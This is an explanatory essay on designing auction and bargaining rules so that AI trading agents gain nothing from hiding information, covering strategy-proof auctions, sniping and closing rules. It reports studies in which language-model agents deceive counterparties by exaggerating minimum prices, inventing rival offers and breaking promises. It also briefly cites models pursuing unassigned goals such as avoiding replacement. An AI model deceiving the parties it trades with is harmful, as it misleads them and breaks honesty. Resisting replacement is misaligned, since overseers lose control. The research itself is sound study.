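# Redesigning interaction rules so AI agents gain nothing from concealing information

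## Auctions, private information and AI agents that trade

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of an auction, negotiation or reporting scheme so that self-interested participants still produce a good result. Economists developed it for people and firms, computer scientists took it up for software in the 1990s, and it now has a new use with AI agents that trade. An AI agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts in a market or negotiation for someone else, called the principal, such as a shopper or a company selling spare parts. The interaction rules set who may act when, what each side can see and say, who gets the goods and who pays what. Some rules let an agent get its principal a better deal by hiding what it knows, so a designer who wants agents to be open looks for rules under which hiding gains them nothing.

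### Private information and value

One side can hide information only if it knows something the other does not. Economists' standard example is the used car. The seller knows whether the car is bad but the buyer cannot tell, so the buyer offers only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then withdraw, and the average gets worse. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply this example to AI in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They argue that AI agents working for a supervising agent create the same problem, because each holds material the supervisor never sees: the text in its context window (the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once), its results and its unshown reasoning. For a shopping agent, the most sensitive item is usually the highest price its principal would pay.

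The information a bidder can hide depends on the kind of value at stake. A private value differs from bidder to bidder and does not depend on what others know. For example, someone who wants a painting for their hallway knows what it is worth to them. A common value is the same for everyone but uncertain, as when companies bid for an oil field and can only estimate how much oil it holds. The company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Many goods have both kinds of value, since even the painting has a resale price.

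In a private-value auction, bidders hide information mainly to avoid paying more. When the item has a common value, they also hide it because a high bid shows rivals that the item may be worth more than they thought.

### Auction formats, with three bidders

Suppose three agents bid for a used camera. Its private value is $100 to Ana, $90 to Ben and $60 to Carla.

In a first-price auction, each agent submits one sealed bid, and the winner pays its own bid. If Ana's agent bids $100 for a camera worth $100 to her and wins, it gains nothing. It would do better to bid just over $90, Ben's value, but it doesn't know that value and has to guess how far below $100 it can safely bid. Bidding below value to pay less is called shading, and the payment rule determines how much an agent gains from it.

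In an ascending auction, the price rises publicly until only one bidder remains. Carla's agent stops at $60, Ben's stops at $90, and Ana's wins at about $90. A clock auction is an ascending auction in which the price rises in steps and each bidder chooses only whether to stay or leave.

Proxy bidding, which eBay uses, raises bids automatically. Ana's agent enters a maximum of $100, and the platform raises its bid only as far as needed to stay ahead, stopping one increment above Ben's $90. Rivals can see the current price and respond during the auction, so the timing of a bid can matter, unlike in a sealed-bid auction.

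A second-price auction reaches nearly the same price without the gradual rise in price. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the highest losing bid. If all three agents bid their true values, Ana's agent wins and pays $90, a gain of $10. The table shows Ana's gain from four possible bids, depending on the highest rival bid.

| Ana's bid | Top rival bids $90 | Top rival bids $97 | Top rival bids $120 |
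|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $95 | $10 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 (true value) | $10 | $3 | 0 |
| $130 | $10 | $3 | −$20 |

No bid beats $100 in any column. If Ana's agent bids $95 and a rival bids $97, she loses a camera she could have had for $3 less than it is worth to her. If it bids $130 and a rival bids $120, she pays $20 more than the camera is worth to her. Ben's and Carla's agents can't do better than bidding truthfully either. To beat Ana's $100 bid, Ben's agent would have to pay $100 for a camera worth $90 to him, and Carla's would lose $40 by doing the same.

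In general, suppose Ana's value is *v* and the highest rival bid is *p*. If she wins, she pays *p* whatever she bid, so she wants to win exactly when *p* is below *v*, and bidding *v* ensures this. A lower bid changes the result only when *p* falls between her bid and *v*, and she then forgoes a profit of *v* − *p*. A higher bid changes the result only when *p* falls between *v* and her bid, and she then wins at a loss of *p* − *v*. William Vickrey published this result in 1961. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of trading rules, explains that the result holds because the price a bidder pays never depends on her own bid.

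Economists call such rules strategy-proof, meaning that truthful reporting is best whatever the others do. Ana's agent does not have to guess Ben's value or how clever his agent is. The proof assumes, however, that Ana knows *v*. If the camera's worth depended partly on what Ben knew about its shutter, she would have no fixed number to report, and the proof would not hold as it stands.

### The revelation principle

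A designer can't try every possible set of rules, but the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson and other economists proved in the 1970s, narrows the search. Suppose a set of rules has an equilibrium, where no participant gains by changing strategy alone. Then there is another set of rules under which participants report their private information directly, the result is the same, and truthful reporting is an equilibrium. For example, if every bidder in a first-price auction would shade their bid in a predictable way, the designer can collect the bidders' true values and apply the same shading to each one, so bidders have no reason to shade the values they report.

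So any outcome a designer can achieve can also be achieved with honest reports. But honesty is guaranteed to be each participant's best choice only if the others are honest too, whereas in the second-price auction it is best whatever the others do. As Aldridge points out, the principle also does not guarantee that the truthful version is simple, fast or even computable. Getting honest reports also costs the designer money. Ana, for example, keeps $10 that a seller who knew her value could have charged her.

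The principle also assumes that the designer follows the announced rules. Suppose the seller in the second-price auction sees bids of $100 and $90 and adds an invented bid of $99. Ana then pays $99, and she cannot check the price because only the seller saw the losing bids. An agent that expects this should not bid $100, so an auction that is strategy-proof as announced now rewards shading. A milder breach with the same effect is that a platform might run today's auction honestly but use Ana's $100 bid to set next week's minimum price. This matters a good deal for an agent that returns to the same platform every day.

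Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes and no limits on what participants may prefer, the only strategy-proof rules let one participant dictate the result. Aldridge lists payments as one way to avoid this problem, and auctions rely on them.

### Delay, silence, understatement and lying

Concealment means keeping private information from others, and an agent can do it in four ways.

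- **Delay.** Ana's agent holds back its $100 bid until the last seconds, so that Ben's has no time to answer. The bid is accurate when it comes.
- **Silence.** A seller's agent lists the camera and leaves out the sticky shutter, or a buyer's agent stays away from the item it most wants.
- **Understatement.** Ana's agent bids $70.
- **Lying.** Ana's agent writes to the seller that a shop across town has the same camera for $55, and there is no such shop.

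Deception is concealment that works by causing a false belief. The invented shop is a clear example. A $70 bid in a first-price auction may deceive nobody, since everyone expects bidders to offer less than the item is worth to them. Silence about the shutter deceives a buyer who takes it as a sign that the shutter works. The distinction is not always clear. If a form asks for the most a principal would pay, an agent that enters $70 has given a false answer, though its motive and the money at stake are the same as for a low bid.

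Most of the evidence from auctions concerns delay, silence and understatement, because a bidder usually submits only a number, which commits it to pay. Language-model agents can write anything, and a rule that removes the incentive to misstate a bid may not remove the incentive to mislead other bidders. In the second-price auction, Ana's agent gains nothing by understating her value. But if it can persuade Ben's agent that the camera is faulty, and Ben's bid drops from $90 to $70, Ana saves $20.

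Removing the incentive to lie would not prevent false statements that agents make for no gain. For example, in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in which the company's Claude models traded employees' belongings, one agent explained a late reply by saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place". The agent had no place to move into, and Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human.

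### Where AI agents trade, and who sets the rules

Simple programs have traded on stock exchanges for decades. According to Aldridge, high-frequency trading firms took over market making (standing ready to both buy and sell) in the late 2000s. The newer agents bargain in ordinary language and run errands for consumers, and the 2026 reports about them describe shopping and bargaining far more than bidding.

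*Project Deal* is the most fully documented case. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the office's Slack channels without human sign-off. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees handed over the actual goods. In Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. That market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what their own principals liked, so bad outcomes among agents do not always come from concealment.

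Anthropic wrote the rules in both experiments, but platforms write them on the open internet, and so far they have mostly been deciding whether to let agents in. Apetrei's *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Verge, describes widely varying policies. eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that place orders without human review. Amazon blocks outside agents entirely, Target admits them in some cases, and Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them. Some users still find ways around the blocks, according to Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026).

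Admission rules barely cover what an agent may hide or hold back once it is inside. Apetrei gives a small example from The RealReal, a site that sells secondhand designer goods. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, could keep a listing on hold by repeatedly adding it to a user's cart. Few human shoppers would have had the patience to do that, and the site had evidently not planned for a shopper that could repeat it indefinitely. The RealReal updated its bot system after the report.

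Aldridge observes that agents now have open protocols for reaching tools, paying and proving identity, but none for deciding who gets a scarce good. Aldridge is affiliated with a company that develops a trading venue, and so has a commercial interest in claiming that this layer is missing, but the description of the protocols holds up regardless of that interest. In x402, one of the payment protocols, the server posts a price and the client either pays it or leaves. A buyer has no reason to misreport anything under a posted price, but some worthwhile trades don't happen because the price is too high.

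Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule for bargaining between two agents, a buyer and a seller, can guarantee all four of these conditions: every worthwhile trade happens, both sides are willing to take part, honesty is an equilibrium, and no outside subsidy is needed. The result applies when each side's value is private and either value could be higher. For example, a seller who would take $50 and a buyer who would pay $60 may each hold out for a better price and fail to trade.

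Researchers disagree about who will write the rules. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, want designers to build agent markets deliberately, auctions included, before one emerges by accident, because agents can make thousands of decisions in the time a person needs to notice one. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more hopeful. They argue that agents make it easy to state preferences, enforce commitments and verify identity, so that rules which once worked only in theory become practical. That is a forecast, and one of the paper's authors works for Amazon, but it fits the second-price example fairly well, since an agent can submit honest bids in a thousand small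 auctions that no person would sit through.

### Changing the rules or changing the agent

A developer can also leave the market as it is and train the agent to behave differently. Anthropic seems to be trying something like this. It has been asking law firms how lawyers push a client's case while still respecting the other side, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article relaying a Financial Times report. The large advantage of training is that a well-trained agent keeps its habits in every market, including those with bad rules. Training may also be the only way to prevent falsehoods that nobody can ever check.

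Its weakness is that the person who runs a market cannot train the agents that trade there. Principals pick their own agents, and if concealing information gets better deals, they have a reason to pick an agent that conceals it. *Project Deal* suggests how much the choice of agent can matter. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Anthropic measured prices and sales, so these results don't show how training or instructions affect honesty.

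Market rules apply to every agent, whoever made it, and can greatly affect how well a market works. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a market with programs that bid at random, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. Aldridge reports that these programs captured nearly as much of the available gains from trade as human traders did, but only with the rule in place. A market can capture these gains without its traders telling the truth. Aldridge also cautions that random traders make independent errors, whereas agents built on the same model may all make the same one.

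Rauba and colleagues divide a designer's tools into a decision rule, which limits what can happen, and a transfer rule, which sets payments and penalties. In their example, the owner of a gold mine cannot see how hard the miner works. Under a flat wage, the miner shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only when the miner finds gold, makes effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433 without any monitoring.

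The bonus works because the miner wants money. Payments are less certain to influence an AI agent. If the agent faithfully pursues its principal's interest, fining the principal gives it a reason to be candid. But Rauba and colleagues also cite experiments in which models pursued goals nobody had assigned them, such as avoiding replacement. An agent like that could keep hiding information even if its principal is fined for it.

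## Working out what an agent gains by hiding information

Before changing any rule, a designer needs to know where the current rules pay agents to hide things. The way to find out is to compare two expected payoffs for the principal: one if the agent discloses what it knows, and one if it conceals it in the most profitable way available. "Expected" means averaged over what the agent doesn't know, such as the other side's value, with each possibility weighted by its probability. Written as a formula, the gain from concealment is

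*G* = max E[*u*(*m*)] − E[*u*(truth)],

where *u* is the principal's payoff and *m* ranges over everything the agent could do instead of disclosing, including staying silent and waiting. If *G* is above zero, the agent has a reason to hide something, and *G* is the amount a new rule has to take away.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to broken promises. In one of its games, players start with five tokens each and put some into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. With three players, each token a player puts in returns half a token to that player. A player that promises five tokens and puts in none therefore ends up with 2.5 more than if it had kept its promise, and the other two end up with 2.5 less each.

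### Five reasons hiding can pay

The first reason is that rivals can respond. If Ana's agent bids $100 for the camera at noon and the auction ends at six, a rival who bids only when outbid has six hours to bid again, so Ana's agent may gain by waiting. Removing this gain means changing the rule that decides when the auction ends.

An agent's report can also set the price it pays, which is why an agent can gain by bidding below its true value in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. Designers can address this incentive through the payment rule.

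When an item has a common value, other bidders also learn from an agent's report what the item is worth, so an oil company with a promising survey would rather not bid early. A designer can discourage waiting with an activity rule, which limits a bidder's later bids according to its earlier ones, or can restrict what bidders see of each other's bids.

Disclosure can also hurt an agent in later dealings. Suppose an honest report gains a buyer $10 today but lets the seller charge $5 more on each of the next ten purchases. The buyer ends up $40 worse off, even if today's auction was strategy-proof. The remedy is to limit who sees the report and what they may use it for.

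Finally, nobody may be able to check a claim. Ana's agent loses nothing by mentioning the invented shop across town, and doing so might bring the price down. Checks help, as do penalties such as a lost stake or a damaged reputation.

An agent often has several of these reasons to hide information at once. A buyer's low opening offer lowers the price directly and also hides the buyer's limit from a seller who may return next month. Changing the payment rule would address only some of the buyer's reasons for making a low offer.

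### A worked example: trading at the halfway price

Suppose Ana still values the camera at $100 but now faces a single seller. Her agent states a value for the camera, and the seller's agent states a cost. If the stated value is at least as high as the stated cost, they trade at the price halfway between the two. The seller's agent states the true cost, which is either $60 or $85, but Ana's agent doesn't know which. The table shows what Ana gains from four values her agent could state.

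| Value Ana's agent states | Seller's cost is $60 | Seller's cost is $85 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (true value) | $20 | $7.50 |
| $85 | $27.50 | $15 |
| $80 | $30 | 0 |
| $60 | $40 | 0 |

If Ana claims $80, the price with the cheap seller falls from $80 to $70, so she gains $10. With the dear seller there is no trade, and she loses the $7.50 she would have made honestly. If *q* is the probability that the seller is dear, lying raises her expected profit when 10(1 − *q*) is more than 7.5*q*, or when *q* is below about 57%.

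Even above 57%, Ana can gain by lying. A claim of $85 gains her $7.50 more than the truth whichever seller she meets, because it lowers the price without ever losing the trade. The formula takes the maximum over everything the agent could say because a designer who finds that one lie gains nothing hasn't ruled out the others.

In this example, shading by one side also encourages shading by the other. If the more expensive seller asks for $92 instead of $85, an honest Ana gains only $4 from that trade, so she has less to lose by claiming $80. Lying is now profitable for her as long as *q* is below about 71%.

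Fixing the price at $90 in advance would remove the reason to lie, and both trades would still happen. This fails when the buyer's value might be below the seller's cost, which is the case the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem covers.

The gain from hiding information also depends on the number of rounds. If Ana's agent can state $80, fail, and then state $90, it risks almost nothing by trying $80 first.

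### What language-model agents hide when they bargain

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested a version of the halfway rule with up to six rounds. In each round, a buyer agent and a seller agent both submitted a price and a free-text message, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. The goods were cheap items such as rice and soap. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' limits, while the other knew its own limit but only a range for its opponent's. Five models each played both roles, with 80 trials per condition.

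Both sides got nothing if they had not agreed by the end of the sixth round. But at least 97.5% of trials in every condition ended in a deal, so agents could exaggerate without much risk.

The informed agents did exaggerate. A judge model scored their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), where 1 meant misleading but technically true. Their average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26 across the five models. In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a minimum price of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. In another, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A second judge model classified more of the statements as outright lies but ranked the experiments in nearly the same order, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

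But misleading the other side didn't get the informed agents a better deal. In all five models the uninformed side did better, although theory predicts that the better-informed side takes most of the gains. When a Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both limits, it got 29% of the gains and the buyer got 70%. Uninformed agents opened with prices beyond their opponent's real limit in about two thirds of trials, and informed agents tended to concede. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from GPT-5.2's trials, the informed seller's disadvantage shrank by about half, so its messages seem to have hurt it. Calculations of what an agent could gain assume that it bargains well, so the designer also has to measure what actual agents earn.

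There is better evidence that agents lose something by disclosing information. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) kept the market rules fixed and changed only what ten models knew about each other. In one experiment, a buyer and a seller exchanged just one offer and one response. GPT-5.1 sellers who had to respond kept 27.4% of the gains in completed deals when the agents knew only that a worthwhile deal existed. They kept 0.4% when each agent could see the other's exact limit, which gives a seller in that position a strong incentive to hide its cost.

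With six messages instead of two, responding GPT-5.1 sellers kept 32.6% even under full disclosure, so the longer conversation removed most of the penalty for disclosure. It helped Grok 4.7 less, and that model's responding sellers still kept only 17.4%. Erdogan and colleagues revealed both sides' limits together, so these figures don't isolate what one agent loses by disclosing alone.

They found a similar effect in a market of three buyers and three sellers, which again used halfway prices but allowed only one round. When agents knew everyone's exact values instead of only their ranking, sellers marked up their costs more with every model, and buyers offered less with all but one. Many worthwhile trades then failed. Claude Opus 5.5 agents captured 94.6% of the available gains with rankings and 64.1% with exact values.

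But disclosure also helps agents find good trades, so any comparison of payoffs must include that benefit. When agents bartered ten kinds of goods instead of two, exact values led to better results than rankings for nine of the ten models, because there were far more possible swaps to search through.

Agents also misdescribe their offers and their alternatives. In the bartering experiment, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a more even deal. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), another study of bargaining, some models invented competing offers, OpenAI's o4-mini most often.

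How much an agent gains from such inventions depends on who hears them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. A purchase counts as a success only if it includes every item and amenity the customer wanted. The conversations were useful, since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when given the three best matches for each request.

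Bansal and colleagues then added false claims to some businesses' descriptions, such as a Michelin listing or 50,000 satisfied customers. GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to those businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Because people wrote the claims, the experiment measures what a lie can earn but not whether agents would choose to tell it. The models are also more than a year old. Still, the results suggest that *G* for an uncheckable claim depends partly on the listener, and that a seller facing a mix of customer agents may profit from lying because of the weakest ones.

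The same market rewarded speed. Between 60% and 100% of the time, customer agents accepted the first proposal they received, which gave quick businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slow ones. Holding back a proposal would have badly hurt a business there, whereas holding back a bid can help in an auction with a fixed end time.

### Telling a payoff-driven lie from a mistake, a habit or an instruction

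An agent that states $80 when its principal's value is $100 may be trying to get a better price. It may also have miscalculated, learned to lowball in training, or followed its principal's instruction to start low. Removing the gain from lying would reliably stop only lies told for that gain, so it helps to know the cause.

The designer can test this by changing one rule and keeping everything else fixed, including the model, the instructions and the values. For example, the price could be set in advance, and Ana's agent would get the camera whenever its stated value is at least that high. Under this rule, stating $80 saves nothing if the price is $70 and loses a good purchase if the price is $90. If the agent switches to stating $100, the halfway price caused the understatement. If it still states $80, the designer can keep the new rule and change the instructions instead.

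Agents sometimes misstate their values even when they gain nothing by it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a second-price auction in which Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. It still won every time, and bidding below 90 saved it nothing, since the next-highest value was 65. Its bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged less than one unit below 90, which looks more like error than deliberate underbidding.

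Shi and colleagues' promise games give a rough idea of how much promise-breaking follows payoffs and how much is error. The researchers told each of nine models what it had supposedly announced, told it to maximise its own payout, and let it act. The models broke 56.6% of the promises. They took 72.9% of the chances to gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, 38.4% of the chances to gain at the group's expense, and 19.3% of the chances to break a promise when this helped neither themselves nor the group. These last breaches can't all have been calculated lies, though a few were gambles that failed. The games differ in more than their payoffs, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changes only one rule. Most models' written reasoning usually showed little sign that they had noticed they were breaking a promise, so a platform that scans agents' reasoning for talk of deceit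 would miss most of these cases.

Instructions can affect how often agents deceive, apart from any effect of payoffs. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a simulated sustainability game announced their next move before making it. Their announcements were false 44% of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65% when they did. Permission accounts for the 21-point rise, but some of the original 44% may have been changes of plan rather than lies. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes bidding agents that deceived by default and deceived more when told they could. They did not win more often as a result, so the extra deception is very unlikely to be a response to payoffs.

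*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) has the most useful design of the group because it varied rules and instructions separately. GPT-5.1 agents played experts who, like car mechanics, know whether a customer needs an expensive repair or a cheap one. The customers, also GPT-5.1 agents, couldn't tell. Some markets had no restrictions, some required experts to charge for the repair they did, and others required them to fix the problem.

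In theory, making experts charge for the repair they actually perform is enough to keep them honest. Customers can compare an expert's profit on each repair and avoid experts who earn more on one than another, so experts should set prices that earn them equal profits, which leaves them no reason to cheat. But the customer agents mostly looked for low prices, and over 16 rounds this rule did no better than no rule. Requiring experts to fix the problem brought every customer into the market in the one-round version, because it didn't depend on customers working anything out.

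Experts with no stated objective cheated when they could, much like those told to be selfish. Telling experts to care about fairness or total welfare nearly ended the cheating in one-round markets. Instructions therefore mattered more than most of the rules, but principals write the instructions, and a principal who profits from cheating won't tell its expert to care about fairness or total welfare.

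If deception is profitable during training, it can become a habit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding only bargaining profit, not deception. Its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. The drop also appeared with goods in price ranges it had never trained on. An agent like this might keep misleading people for some time after a rule change removed the benefit, so a test of only a few rounds could wrongly suggest that the old rule wasn't the cause.

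### How far evidence about bids applies to lies

The same payoff comparison works for lies and for late or low bids, but three differences limit how much of the auction evidence applies to lies.

A bid usually commits an agent in a way that a message doesn't. When Ana's agent bids $80 under the halfway rule, it risks losing the trade with the expensive seller. If it only writes that $80 is her limit, it can offer another $10 as soon as the seller refuses, so it no longer faces the possible $7.50 loss that discouraged the low bid. In this respect, auction evidence probably understates the incentive to lie.

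A lie also has to be believed to work, whereas a low bid affects the price even if everybody knows it is low. If sellers expect every buyer to plead poverty, a buyer gains nothing by doing so. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. In theory, such messages can become worthless when the two sides want opposite things, but in practice listeners are often more trusting. Uninformed agents in the *Used Car Salesbots?* trials scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity on a scale where 2 was neutral.

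Reluctance to lie also matters. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several experiments in which people revealed more of the truth than their interests would predict. Many people who would bid low would not invent a shop. Language models may have picked up a similar reluctance from human text or safety training, but the bargaining results above suggest that it is fairly weak, at least for misleading statements that aren't outright lies.

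An agent can make the same profit through its messages or through the numbers it states. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues took messages away from the buyer they had trained for profit, it lost almost all of its price advantage. The trained seller kept its price advantage without messages but closed 2.5% of deals instead of 63%. A payment rule that made the buyer's stated number harmless would have done little to stop it from getting a discount through its messages.

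Auction evidence applies best when the lie is a number submitted as a bid, as when an agent falsely enters $80 as its principal's maximum. It is much less useful for false claims about the goods, because a bid says nothing about their condition, such as whether a shutter sticks.

There is some direct evidence for those claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) had a sender agent describe a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to a receiver agent, which could pay to check some of the details. It tested the same pair of models under three sets of rules. When the receiver could check nothing, false claims rose sharply, though the lack of checks may not explain the whole rise because that version also let the sender make claims for free. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, false claims almost vanished,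 but the sender left out unfavourable details instead.

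## Choosing how the interaction ends

An agent that expects rivals to answer its bid has a reason to hold the bid back, and whether this works depends largely on the closing rule. Under a hard close, the auction ends at a fixed time, so an agent can bid too late for rivals to respond, which is called sniping. Under a soft close, any late bid extends the auction, giving rivals time to respond.

### Why a hard close rewards sniping

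Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents compete again for the camera, which is worth $100 to Ana and $90 to Ben. The auction uses proxy bidding with a $1 increment. Ben's agent has bid $50 and raises its bid only when someone outbids it. Bids sent in the last seconds reach the platform 80% of the time.

If Ana's agent enters $100 early, Ben's agent keeps raising its bid until it reaches $90. Ana wins at $91 and gains $9. If her agent snipes under a hard close and the bid arrives, Ben's agent can't react, so she pays $51 and gains $49. The bid arrives 80% of the time, so her average gain is 0.8 × $49, or $39.20. Under a soft close, a snipe that arrives extends the auction, so Ben's agent again goes up to $90 and Ana gains $9. Her average gain is then 0.8 × $9, or $7.20.

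| When Ana's agent bids | Hard close | Soft close |
|---|---|---|
| Early | $9 | $9 |
| In the last seconds | $39.20 | $7.20 |

Waiting therefore gains Ana $30.20 under the hard close and costs her $1.80 under the soft one, because the soft close removes the benefit of sniping but leaves the risk that a late bid won't arrive. The incentive to snipe under a hard close is also difficult to remove by other means. Even if only one late bid in five arrived, sniping would earn her $9.80 on average, slightly more than bidding early.

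Sniping can also give the camera to the person who values it less. If Ana valued it at $80, an early bid would lose to Ben's agent. A snipe that arrived in time would win it for her at $51, although Ben would have paid up to $90.

eBay has long advised people to enter their true maximum once, early on, and the argument for truthful bidding in a second-price auction seems to support this advice. But that argument treats the rival bids as fixed, whereas Ben's final bid depends on when Ana's agent acts. Ockenfels and Roth (2006), in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, proved that no single strategy is best against every rival in an eBay-style auction. Waiting is best against a rival that bids the minimum and jumps to a huge bid once outbid. Against a rival that never bids at all, waiting only risks losing the item. If Ben's agent had entered $90 at the start, Ana would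 gain $9 by bidding early and $7.20 by sniping.

A soft close doesn't make any one strategy always best either, but it removes the profit from sniping against rivals who raise only when outbid. Such rivals are common. Ockenfels and Roth found that 38% of bidders in 308 eBay auctions from October 2000 bid more than once, and that these bidders tended to be less experienced.

### When every bidder waits

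Sniping can be profitable even if nobody raises bids in small steps. Ockenfels and Roth describe two bidders who both value an item at *H*, in an auction with a minimum bid of *m*, where each late bid arrives with probability *p*. Both wait until the last moment to bid *H*. If one bids early, the other immediately bids *H*, and the resulting price war leaves neither with a profit.

Neither bidder can gain by moving first, so both keep waiting. A bidder then profits when its own bid arrives and the other's gets lost, which gives each an expected profit of

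*p*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *m*).

If two bidders both bid late on an item worth $100 to each of them, with a $10 minimum and an 80% chance that each bid arrives, each expects to gain $14.40 instead of nothing. The seller earns less because at least one bid is lost 36% of the time, including the 4% of the time when both are lost and the item goes unsold. Economists call this late bidding tacit collusion, which means that rivals compete less without an explicit agreement.

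This kind of waiting depends on an unreliable connection. If every late bid arrives, *p* is 1 and the expected profit is zero. A platform could remove this reason to wait by handling late bids more reliably, but sniping Ben's agent would then be worth the full $49.

Under a soft close, bidders have no reason to all wait until the last moment to bid. Each new bid must raise the price by at least one increment, and no sensible bidder goes above its value, so the auction can be extended only a limited number of times. In the last possible extension, anyone who still wants the item bids early, while bids are certain to arrive. Bidders know that this early bidding will drive up the price, so they gain nothing by waiting in the extension before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, back to the start of the auction. The proof needs the small assumption that a bidder who would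 make zero profit either way prefers to win.

### Experts who hide what they know

When an item has a common value, an early bid also gives away information. Ockenfels and Roth illustrate this with a dealer and a collector bidding on an antique, where only the dealer can tell whether it is genuine. Suppose a genuine piece is worth $95 to the dealer and $100 to the collector, a fake is worth nothing to either, and the minimum bid is $20.

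The dealer never bids on a fake, so if the collector recognises the dealer's bid, they know the piece is genuine and outbid the dealer. The dealer therefore snipes, bidding too late for the collector to respond. The collector could try a blind bid of $20, but it would win a genuine piece only when the dealer's snipe failed to arrive. If 80% of snipes arrive, the blind bid loses money on average once more than about 44% of pieces are fakes. Above that share, the collector stays out and the dealer gets genuine pieces at the minimum price.

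Under a soft close, the dealer in this model never wins, because the collector always has time to respond to a bid. The dealer's knowledge is therefore worth nothing in this auction, which removes the reason to delay a bid but also the reason to bid at all.

### Late bids on eBay and Amazon

Amazon also ran auctions in the late 1990s, under rules much like eBay's except for the ending. eBay auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon auctions continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared 480 auctions that finished between October 1999 and January 2000, with 120 auctions of computers and 120 of antiques from each site.

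| Auctions whose last bid came in the final... | eBay (of 240) | Amazon (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| hour | 163 | 54 |
| ten minutes | 132 | 28 |
| minute | 89 | 1 |
| ten seconds | 29 | 0 |

A late bid on Amazon moved the deadline, so Roth and Ockenfels timed each late bid against the deadline that would have applied without it. On eBay, the price sometimes doubled in the last minute, so the price an hour before the end could be a poor guide to the final price.

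Procrastination, or search pages that list auctions about to end, might cause late bidding, but the effect would be similar on both sites. Neither explains the effect of experience, which Roth and Ockenfels measured by the number of ratings a bidder had received. More experienced bidders bid later on eBay and earlier on Amazon, though the Amazon result was statistically weak.

Some evidence suggests that experts were hiding what they knew. On eBay, 59% of antiques auctions had a bid in the last five minutes, compared with 40% of computer auctions. On Amazon, both figures were about 3%. Anyone could look up a computer's retail price, but valuing an antique often took an expert's judgement. (The paper's conclusion swaps the two categories by mistake.) However, Ockenfels and Roth found no significant difference between antiques and computers in the 308 later eBay auctions. They suggest that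 a new eBay site for dealers may have drawn the experts away. The evidence about experts is therefore much weaker than the evidence about closing rules.

Roth and Ockenfels also sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute on eBay, and a fifth of them replied. Of these, 91% said they usually planned to bid late, mostly to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. About 10%, all antiques bidders and mostly experienced, said that bidding late kept valuable information from others. One explained that when a known expert bids early, "you have authenticated the item for free". The replies help explain why people bid late, but they come from a small group chosen because they had done so.

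Sniping was risky for these bidders. Most had at least once started a bid that didn't get through before the auction closed, and most had at least once planned to bid late but been unable to. Their median estimate was that each problem occurred 10% of the time.

The comparison's main weakness is that buyers and sellers chose which site to use. eBay had about ten times as many computer listings, and expert antiques buyers may have gathered there. Self-selection doesn't easily explain why experience had opposite effects on the two sites, but it could have made the gap look larger. Roth and Ockenfels also cite preliminary work on Yahoo's auctions, where each seller chose between a hard close and a five-minute extension. The effect on late bidding was less clear there.

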